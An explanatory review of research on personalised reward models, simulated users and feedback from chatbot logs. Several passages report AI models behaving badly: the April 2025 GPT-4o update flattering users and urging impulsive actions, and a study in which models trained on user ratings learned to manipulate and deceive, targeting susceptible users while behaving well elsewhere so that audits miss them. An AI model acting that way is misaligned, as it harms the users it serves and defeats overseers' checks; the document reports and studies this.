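An average can also hide poor results for unusual users. One simulated user in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The shared reward model failed for this user, while a separate reward model worked well. The user-embedding method helped only partly, despite its better average.

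Dong and colleagues also found side effects when they fine-tuned a reward model on individual users' choices. The model had handled safety and reasoning well, but its accuracy on both fell by up to 20% on a standard benchmark. The losses followed fine-tuning on P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, where it also improved predictions of users' choices, but not on TL;DR, where there was little to gain. This is probably because a model trained only on one user's choices gradually loses other skills. If so, mixing in general training data might prevent some of the damage.

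### Knowing what a user wants and checking for it

An AI rater can misjudge a reply because it doesn't know what the user wants or because it can't tell whether the reply provides it. *Personalized RewardBench* by Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) helps separate these two causes. It contains 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and another that avoided them. For a user with a problem at work, for example, one of the points was how to communicate with a supervisor. The preferred answer encouraged the user to talk to the supervisor, while the rejected one discussed only technical matters.

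No model scored above 76% in any of the three subject areas. But the models received only the question and the two answers, so the scores don't measure how well they use information about a person. They beat the 50% expected from guessing because many of the points, such as talking to one's supervisor, are things almost anybody would want. The rejected answers were also slightly worse in general. Human annotators rated their accuracy, relevance and helpfulness at 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred answers.

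When Gemini 3 Flash was also given the list of points the user wanted, it chose correctly 98–99% of the time. General reward models became less accurate when they were given the user's raw history instead. Training another model to predict the points from that history restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above what it had been without the history. The main difficulty was therefore working out what the user wanted. Checking answers for those points was easy, though the test made it especially easy because one answer was designed to avoid all of them.

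However, the human annotators graded the answers against the list, and no user chose between them, so the ratings don't show which answer the person who asked would have preferred.

A good score on such pairs also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will be useful. Ma and colleagues had six reward models each pick the best of 16 new replies to every question. An AI rater with the list of points then graded the picks. The reward model with the lowest accuracy on the original pairs ranked second of the six by these grades.

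In September 2026, three of the same researchers tested whether general reward models could find a user's style among a larger number of samples. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) used a language model to write 64 responses to each prompt in nine datasets, covering tasks such as headlines, tweets and long answers to questions. The researchers measured how many words each response shared, in the same order, with text the user had written. They then used four general reward models, which also received the user's profile, to try to pick the best response.

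Always picking the response that overlaps most with the user's text gives the largest possible gain over a single sample. The best of the four reward models captured at most 23% of that gain, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets. On long-answer tasks, the reward models' picks were on average no closer to the user's text than a single random sample, however many responses they could choose from.

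Some of the possible gain is probably luck, because one of 64 responses will often happen to share more words with the user's text. The best response by this measure was also the best by a second measure of overlap in only 12–37% of cases. The way somebody writes a headline is also weak evidence of what they want to read, and the study had no human judges. But there was a pattern to learn, because a ranking model trained on the first measure beat all four reward models on every dataset, even by the second measure, with less than a thousandth of their parameters.

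### Right about the crowd, wrong about the person

The simulated half of PRISM-X compares simulated users with the people they imitate. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, values and written wishes for how an AI model should behave, then had it play that participant. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations with the four models and ranked them. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four models before ranking them.

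| Source of the ranking | Correlation with people's overall scores for the models | Same favourite as the participant | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the real conversations | 0.99 | 40.1% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.98 | 32.3% | 56% |
| The participant's own ratings | – | 68.8% | 79% |
| Random ranking | – | 25% | 50% |

The percentages in the last column follow from the rank correlations that Kirk and colleagues report. The 68.8% comes from comparing participants' ratings with their rankings in the same round. If participants had ranked the models again days later, they would probably have agreed with themselves less often, so the figure is a high standard for a simulator.

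A simulator can get the overall result right with almost no information about individuals. Suppose 60% of people prefer model A and 40% prefer model B. A simulator that ignores the person and picks A at random 60% of the time will reproduce the overall split, but on average it will agree with people only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. In PRISM-X, always guessing that the user ranked the personalised model first would have been right in about a third of rounds, based on the odds of each model ranking first. GPT-4o did no better when it held its own conversations.

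The near-perfect correlations also cover only four models, some of which were far apart in performance. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, it ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, the opposite of the human result. Those two models were the closest in performance, and comparing them tests whether individual data adds anything.

Part of the problem was the order in which GPT-4o saw the models. After holding its own conversations, it ranked the first model in the list best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%. People ranked the model in each screen position best between 23% and 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, which spread the error evenly across the four models and kept it from biasing the overall ranking, but it still affected individual judgements.

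The simulated conversations also differed from the real ones. GPT-4o chose familiar subjects such as universal basic income and work–life balance, while people also brought up abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and recent news. People's messages averaged 7.3 on a 10-point scale of naturalness, and GPT-4o's averaged 2.3. In conversations with real people, flattery by either side tended to produce more flattery from the other, whereas a more flattering message from a simulated user made the model's next reply less sycophantic. A developer who tested for sycophancy with this simulator could miss how it builds up in real conversations.

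GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues describe their prompting as relatively naive. But the newer GPT-5.2 struggled with a similar task in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the study in which people judged replies to their own queries. GPT-5.2 had to predict whether a person had preferred the reply that used their memories or the one that didn't, across 291 pairs in which the person had called one reply much better.

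| Predictor | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the reply without memories | 55.0% |
| General reward model, shown the memories | 52.9% |
| General reward model, not shown the memories | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.2, judging directly | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2, with a list of criteria | 59.6% |
| Model trained on other participants' choices | 72.8% |

(The study's introduction gives 59.6% as the score for direct judging, but its results attribute that figure to the version with criteria.)

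With 291 pairs, each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so GPT-5.2 wasn't clearly better than always choosing the reply without memories. Both kinds of AI rater chose the reply with memories too often. People preferred it in 45% of these pairs, while GPT-5.2 chose it in 67% and the general reward model chose it in 81% when it could see the memories. A developer who relied on either rater could easily judge a memory feature a success when most users would have preferred the replies without it.

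The trained model, the most accurate predictor in the study, combines 12 features of the two replies, such as their relative length, their number of headings and whether the memories were relevant. It learned how much weight to give each feature from other participants' choices. It had no record of the tested person's earlier choices, so it used the same weights for everyone. Its 72.8% accuracy is close to the 73.9% of clear preferences that people repeated three days later, but higher accuracy may be possible. If people's repeated choices are independent, a system that knew everyone's usual preference could be right up to about 85% of the time.

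### Two ways of asking for the same preference

Many training pipelines treat an AI rater's answers as measurements of one underlying utility. If that is correct, different ways of asking should give compatible answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, using prices because dollars provide a common scale. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, short descriptions of what a traveller or tenant wanted. They asked for the most that person would pay for a single flight, apartment or hotel room. They also showed the models two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

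Suppose a model answers the first question with $500 for flight X and $420 for flight Y. If both flights cost $400, Y would have to become $80 cheaper to be as attractive as X. If the model answers $30 when it sees the two offers together, no single set of utilities can fit all three answers.

The team asked each question 15 times and compared the averages, so the test could separate lasting contradictions from random variation. Depending on the model, the two methods gave significantly different answers in 41.7% to 87.5% of 48 comparisons. They clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2.1% to 12.5%. For flights and apartments, the typical error after fitting the best single set of utilities was 2–6% of the price, but for hotels it was 19–45%. (A low rate of significant contradictions can simply mean that a model's answers are noisy. Qwen 3.6 27B had the lowest rate and also the largest error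 for hotels.)

Ford and colleagues didn't test people, whose stated prices also depend on how a question is worded, so the results don't show that AI raters are less consistent than humans. The researchers also didn't test ratings of chatbot replies, but their results are still a reason for caution with datasets such as UltraFeedback, which turn separate numerical ratings into pairs. When the question changed, the direction of a preference was much more stable than its size, so a developer has more reason to trust which reply an AI rater prefers than how strongly it prefers it.

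### Where AI raters are useful

AI raters are attractive mainly because people are slow and hard to bring back for repeated tests. The 530 participants in PRISM-X spent an average of 52 minutes each, which comes to about £5,500 in pay at £12 an hour. A company can afford that, but the money covered only one comparison of four models. A team that wants to try 50 versions of a reward model can't ask the same 530 people to return 50 times, whereas an AI rater can judge every version overnight.

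Simulated users also have known preferences, which allows some experiments that would be hard to do with people. Wang and colleagues swapped labels to reverse simulated users' tastes and test whether a model detected the change, but nobody can ask Ruth to reverse hers. Dong and colleagues argue that a simulation doesn't have to be perfect to help researchers develop better methods. Their argument is most convincing when a method fails, because a method that can't learn a perfectly consistent user's tastes from plenty of data will probably do no better with a real person. Passing the same test is much weaker evidence that a method will work for real people, as the small gains on PRISM and TL;DR suggest.

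The evidence also supports using AI raters to screen systems that differ substantially. Both simulations in PRISM-X ranked the two fine-tuned models highest, the generic model next and the prompted model last, as people did. A developer could use such a simulation to discard the weakest candidates before paying for a human study. AI raters are also well suited to checking whether a reply meets requirements that the user has written down. Using the list of points from Personalized RewardBench, an AI rater agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of pairs.

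AI raters are a poor source of labels for an individual's unstated tastes. If a developer had used GPT-4o's judgements of the real conversations to personalise a chatbot for each PRISM-X participant, about 60% of the favourites in the training data would have been wrong. Simulated users also cannot show how much people will gain from personalisation, because the designer decides how much they disagree and how consistent they are.

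A modest amount of human data can reveal bias in an AI rater. In the memory study, 291 clear judgements were enough to show that both AI raters chose personalised replies far too often. Finding that bias requires asking the people whose memories the system is using, though they don't each need to provide a long history.

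## Preference signals in the logs of deployed chatbots

Companies that run chatbots already have records of people asking their own questions, sometimes over months. If Omar gets the two-line answer about freezing rice, he might ask how long the rice keeps, rephrase his question, complain that the answer is too short, or give up on planning his lunches. A ranked pair doesn't include any of these reactions. If the company links his conversations, it can also check whether he asks for more detail every time.

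Most public research on chatbot logs uses WildChat. To build *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's chat models from April 2023 to May 2024 to anyone who agreed to the release of their conversations. They collected about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. The conversations average about 2.5 turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. About 41% have more than one turn, and 3.7% have more than ten. The other 59% ended after the first reply, so they contain no follow-up to learn from. The history for each address is also short, at about five conversations on average.

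### From a complaint to a preference pair

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, developed an early method for turning these logs into an ordinary preference dataset:

1. **Find the complaint.** GPT-4 checks each user message against nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision or pointing out an error.
2. **Take the reply that caused it.** This reply becomes the rejected response, and the conversation before it becomes the prompt.
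3. **Summarise what the user wanted.** GPT-4 turns the feedback into a short description, for example that the user prefers concise and direct answers.
4. **Write a better reply.** GPT-4 answers the prompt again with this description in its instructions, along with a reminder to be safe. The new answer becomes the preferred response.

The method produced 20,281 pairs. In a second version, the model being trained writes both responses, one with the description and one without. The team then drops pairs where a GPT-4 judge finds that the description didn't help.

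The user never saw the preferred response in each pair, so that response is a guess at what they wanted. Shi and colleagues checked 500 pairs with a GPT-4 judge that had the users' descriptions. The judge chose GPT-4's new replies more than 70% of the time, but chose those of smaller models only about half the time.

They then compared training on these pairs with training on UltraFeedback's prompts, for which they generated new responses that GPT-4 rated. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic chat benchmark.

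| Model | Before training | UltraFeedback, GPT-4's replies | WildFeedback, GPT-4's replies | UltraFeedback, model's own replies | WildFeedback, model's own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 32.5% | 34.9% | 27.2% | 29.0% |
| Llama 3 | 22.9% | 32.2% | 34.2% | 28.8% | 30.1% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 40.6% | 39.4% | 38.3% | 42.6% |

WildFeedback did better in five of the six comparisons, by 1 to 4 points. Most of the improvement over the untrained models also appeared with UltraFeedback, which contains no user feedback. In the version with GPT-4's replies, the rejected responses came from older models than the preferred ones, so the models may have partly learned to imitate a better model.

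The researchers wanted to find preferences that most users share rather than serve individuals, so they built their test set by sorting prompts and preferences into 70 clusters and taking the ten most typical examples from each. This probably excluded unusual tastes.

### Adding each user's history

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) grouped WildChat's conversations by user and had a language model write a persona for each one, briefly describing the preferences their history suggests. Among 5,000 users, 36% seemed to prefer concise replies, 50% seemed to prefer expansive ones, and the rest showed no clear preference, so Ruth and Omar's disagreement may be common. But the model inferred these preferences from what people asked for, and somebody who used ChatGPT to write long stories may still want a short answer about rice. Jin and colleagues noticed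 such cases, including users who wanted every step in maths but only the main point in everyday advice.

A persona also saves the model from searching through a long history. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found in tests with synthetic users that models followed preferences less well as the history grew longer and the hints became less direct.

Jin and colleagues make preference pairs in two ways. In **user-guided rewrites**, the model revises a reply that drew feedback, and the revision becomes the preferred response. **User-based rewards** cover requests without feedback. The model writes 64 replies, an existing reward model scores them with the persona in its input, and the best and worst replies form a pair. Both methods then use the DPO loss, with the persona in the prompts of both the model being trained and the reference model. The persona serves the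 same purpose as the user embedding in P-DPO, but Ruth could read and correct a persona, unlike a list of vectors.

To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the team replaced its replies with new ones from Llama 3.1 8B. This creates the same mismatch as in HelpSteer3, because the users' complaints were about replies that are no longer in the data.

For the main test, the team held out the last five conversations of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model compared each new reply with ChatGPT's original reply. The table shows how often the new reply won when the model had the user's persona in its prompt.

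| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Fit with the user's persona | Following the request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 29.2% | 31.3% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 54.6% | 40.4% | 47.3% |
| User-guided rewrites | 62.5% | 44.5% | 54.9% |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 54.2% | 42.8% | 48.4% |
| User-based rewards | 62.3% | 44.7% | 52.5% |

About two thirds of the overall gain from user-guided rewrites remained without the feedback, and about four fifths of the gain from user-based rewards remained without the persona. These shares are close to those in PRISM-X and the FSPO experiments. The individual information did improve the fit with the persona, by about 8 points in each case, though o3 wrote the personas it used for grading.

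Ten people then judged 50 replies each. They preferred the two trained models to the original Llama 73% and 74% of the time. They judged other people's conversations and didn't compare the trained models with the versions that lacked the feedback or the persona, so these results are weak evidence about personalisation.

The method also depends heavily on filtering. Jin and colleagues used reward models to discard poor prompts and rewrites. Without this step, the gain from user-guided rewrites fell from about 23 points to 2.5. The feedback was therefore of little use without reward models, which usually learn from ranked pairs.

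Models may learn more easily from corrections of fact than from expressions of taste. In a separate experiment, simulated users pointed out which step of a maths solution was wrong without explaining how to fix it. Training on rewrites based on these hints raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

### How noisy the follow-ups are

Estimates of how much feedback WildChat contains vary widely. Shi and colleagues found clear signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 13% of multi-turn conversations, while *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports feedback in 485 of the first 1,000. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, classified 17% of follow-up messages as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neutral. Jin and colleagues found that about 36% of follow-ups were new attempts that included feedback. Liu, Zhang and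 Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages.

Some of this variation arises because one study counts conversations and another counts messages, but the definitions differ too. Suppose Omar reads the short answer and asks, "How long does it keep?" Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as negative feedback. Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as a positive sign that the user is engaged, so Omar's message could lower the reply's score in one dataset and raise it in the other.

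Detecting feedback automatically also introduces errors. In the hand-labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained any. Praise can be misleading even when a model detects it correctly. Liu and colleagues found that users often praised a chatbot for complying with a request it should have refused.

They also tested whether training on the feedback helps. The table shows their results with WildChat data for two older models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B. WildBench's requests are longer and more complex than MT-Bench's questions.

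| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Original replies, labelled good or bad | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini's answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini's answers to prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

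Using the content of the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench but lower scores on WildBench than ignoring that content. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. Pooling different users' feedback makes this worse. If Omar's complaint makes a full page the preferred answer to "Can I freeze cooked rice?", a model that doesn't know who is asking will learn to give Ruth a full page too.

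Peng and colleagues had more success with a reward model trained on 186,000 replies, without any ranked pairs. Each reply had a satisfaction level from 1 to 4, inferred from the user's follow-up. On a test of human preferences, their 8-billion-parameter version scored 62.5%, while eight conventional reward models scored between 59% and 65%. It beat all eight on a test designed to catch models that rate style above accuracy.

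Correcting about 0.3% of the data had a surprisingly large effect on safety. An AI model identified 572 cases in which the user had complained about a justified refusal. With those labels corrected, the 4-billion-parameter version preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without the corrections. But when the request was harmless, it preferred the helpful answer only 72.0% of the time, down from 97.0%, a drop that Peng and colleagues don't discuss.

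Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without labels altogether. Their model evaluates the original reply twice, the second time with the user's follow-up in the prompt. If a token has probability p the first time and q the second time, given the tokens before it, then

$$\text{score}=\log\frac{q}{p}$$

In one example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects that they wanted only YES or NO. Suppose this objection lowers the model's probability of continuing after "YES" from 0.4 to 0.1. The continuation then scores log(0.1/0.4) ≈ −1.4, so training makes it less likely. A follow-up about something unrelated barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

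Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3% to 51.9% after the model was trained on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. After the same training, the win rate of a version of Olmo 3 that had already been through DPO rose from 50.4% to 51.8%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points but got slightly worse at hard maths and coding prompts. Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points when it was trained on conversations chosen at random from WildChat.

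The method looked much stronger at personalisation, where Qwen3-4B beat its starting version more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges with one user. However, that user was simulated. It always preferred concise, casual answers and replied to every message, whereas real users are less consistent and most leave the conversation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

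OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

Users also seemed to like the model in a small trial before its release, and the automatic tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response.

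This episode is strong evidence that feedback from real users is not automatically better than annotators' rankings. The users were judging replies to their own messages, for their own purposes, and their approval was still misleading. The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because, like the new reward, it relied largely on whether people liked what they had just read. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first post on the subject, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a label for a single reply, much like a ranking, and nothing in either post suggests that the reward took account of which user gave the rating.

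OpenAI had made several changes at once, including the use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself, so the episode doesn't prove that the thumbs data caused the sycophancy. The company still considers thumbs useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. User feedback was also among the signals it was monitoring when it recognised the problem.

Ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude raise a similar concern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. In some, people asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and apparently sent them. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But users gave a thumbs-up to moderate and severe cases more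 often than to conversations in general. Some people who had sent AI-written messages later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

These users saw only one reply, so their ratings don't show that they would have chosen it over a better one. Ordinary preference training also doesn't reliably prevent disempowering replies. On synthetic prompts, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score.

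Adapting to individual users could make manipulation harder to find. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving well with everyone else. A random audit of 50 conversations with such a model would have a 36% chance of including no susceptible users.

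### Silence and the replies nobody saw

A chatbot's logs can be identical for a user who found an answer useful and one who didn't. For example, one user might read a two-line answer, put her rice in the freezer as it suggested and close the chat, while another finds the same answer useless and searches the web instead.

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for failures that users don't mention. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. The labels showed some kind of failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The most common pattern was the walkaway, an abrupt and unexplained end to the conversation.

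Because 79% of the chatbot failures had no overt sign, a company that looks only for complaints could miss most of them. The share fell to 50% in multi-turn conversations, where users had at least one chance to complain. The 79% figure doesn't measure how many users were unhappy, because nobody asked them, and a user may also leave abruptly after quickly getting what they wanted. In a test sample, GPT-5.4's labels matched 94% of Claude's, but both models could make the same mistake about what a user wanted.

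Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 prompts from single-turn conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The second result was almost guaranteed, because those users had sent only one message and never saw the new replies.

The complaints that appear are a skewed sample. Shi and colleagues point out that users comment about twice as often when they are dissatisfied. Suppose a chatbot gives everyone short answers and 70% of users like them. Nearly all the comments about length will come from the other 30%, and a model trained on those comments will learn to write longer answers for everyone. Ranked pairs have an advantage here because an annotator who likes the short reply still has to choose it.

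The chatbot may also have shaped the preferences in its log. If Omar asks for detail and keeps getting padding, he may start asking for short answers, and a persona based on his history would then describe him as someone who likes brevity. In PRISM-X, flattery from either side tended to draw more flattery from the other, so the end of a conversation is a poor guide to what the user wanted at the start. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but they can't tell whether this reflects changes in the models, in users' trust in them, or in the mix of people giving feedback.

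A company can fill some of these gaps with experiments. If it gave a random half of users longer answers, it could compare how often each group rephrased a question or came back the next week. That would show which length worked better on average, even though each person saw only one version. To learn what works for Omar in particular, the company would have to vary his answers many times and track the results.

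### Keeping a history of one person

Linking a person's conversations makes a log more useful for personalisation but also more revealing. One chat may mention an employer, another a neighbourhood and a third an illness, and together these details could identify someone even if no single chat would.

WildChat's users had to accept a data agreement and then a second confirmation before they could start chatting. Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details in ten or more languages. They also hashed the IP addresses, replacing each with a code that is the same every time the address appears. They acknowledge that researchers could use these codes, together with browser details, to link a user's conversations. Jin and colleagues' personas require this kind of link, but someone who agreed to share a chat about a cover letter may not have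 expected a model to write a profile of their tastes.

An IP address isn't a good identifier for personalisation. Zhao and colleagues noticed that some users' addresses changed during a conversation. Two people who share a home connection but prefer answers of different lengths could also look like one person with inconsistent preferences.

Stronger privacy protection limits what researchers can learn from chat logs. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a privacy-preserving analysis tool, and privacy restrictions meant they could examine only one conversation at a time. They could find regret that a user expressed in the same chat, but they couldn't check whether a user who was pleased at first felt differently later.

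Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and rules on the use of such data. They also warn that their method can't distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour, and suggest giving the model principles for interpreting feedback. Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained on people's conversations may leak private details from those conversations.

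After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before releases, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a launch. It also said it would let users choose between several default personalities, in addition to the custom instructions they could already write. Ruth could ask once for short answers, and the company wouldn't need to infer that preference from her history. PRISM-X's participants were more comfortable with this kind of personalisation than with a system that gathers information in the background. But it only works for preferences that people can put into words, and Ruth may not know that she wants a two-line answer about rice and a two-page answer about her mortgage until she has seen answers of the wrong length.
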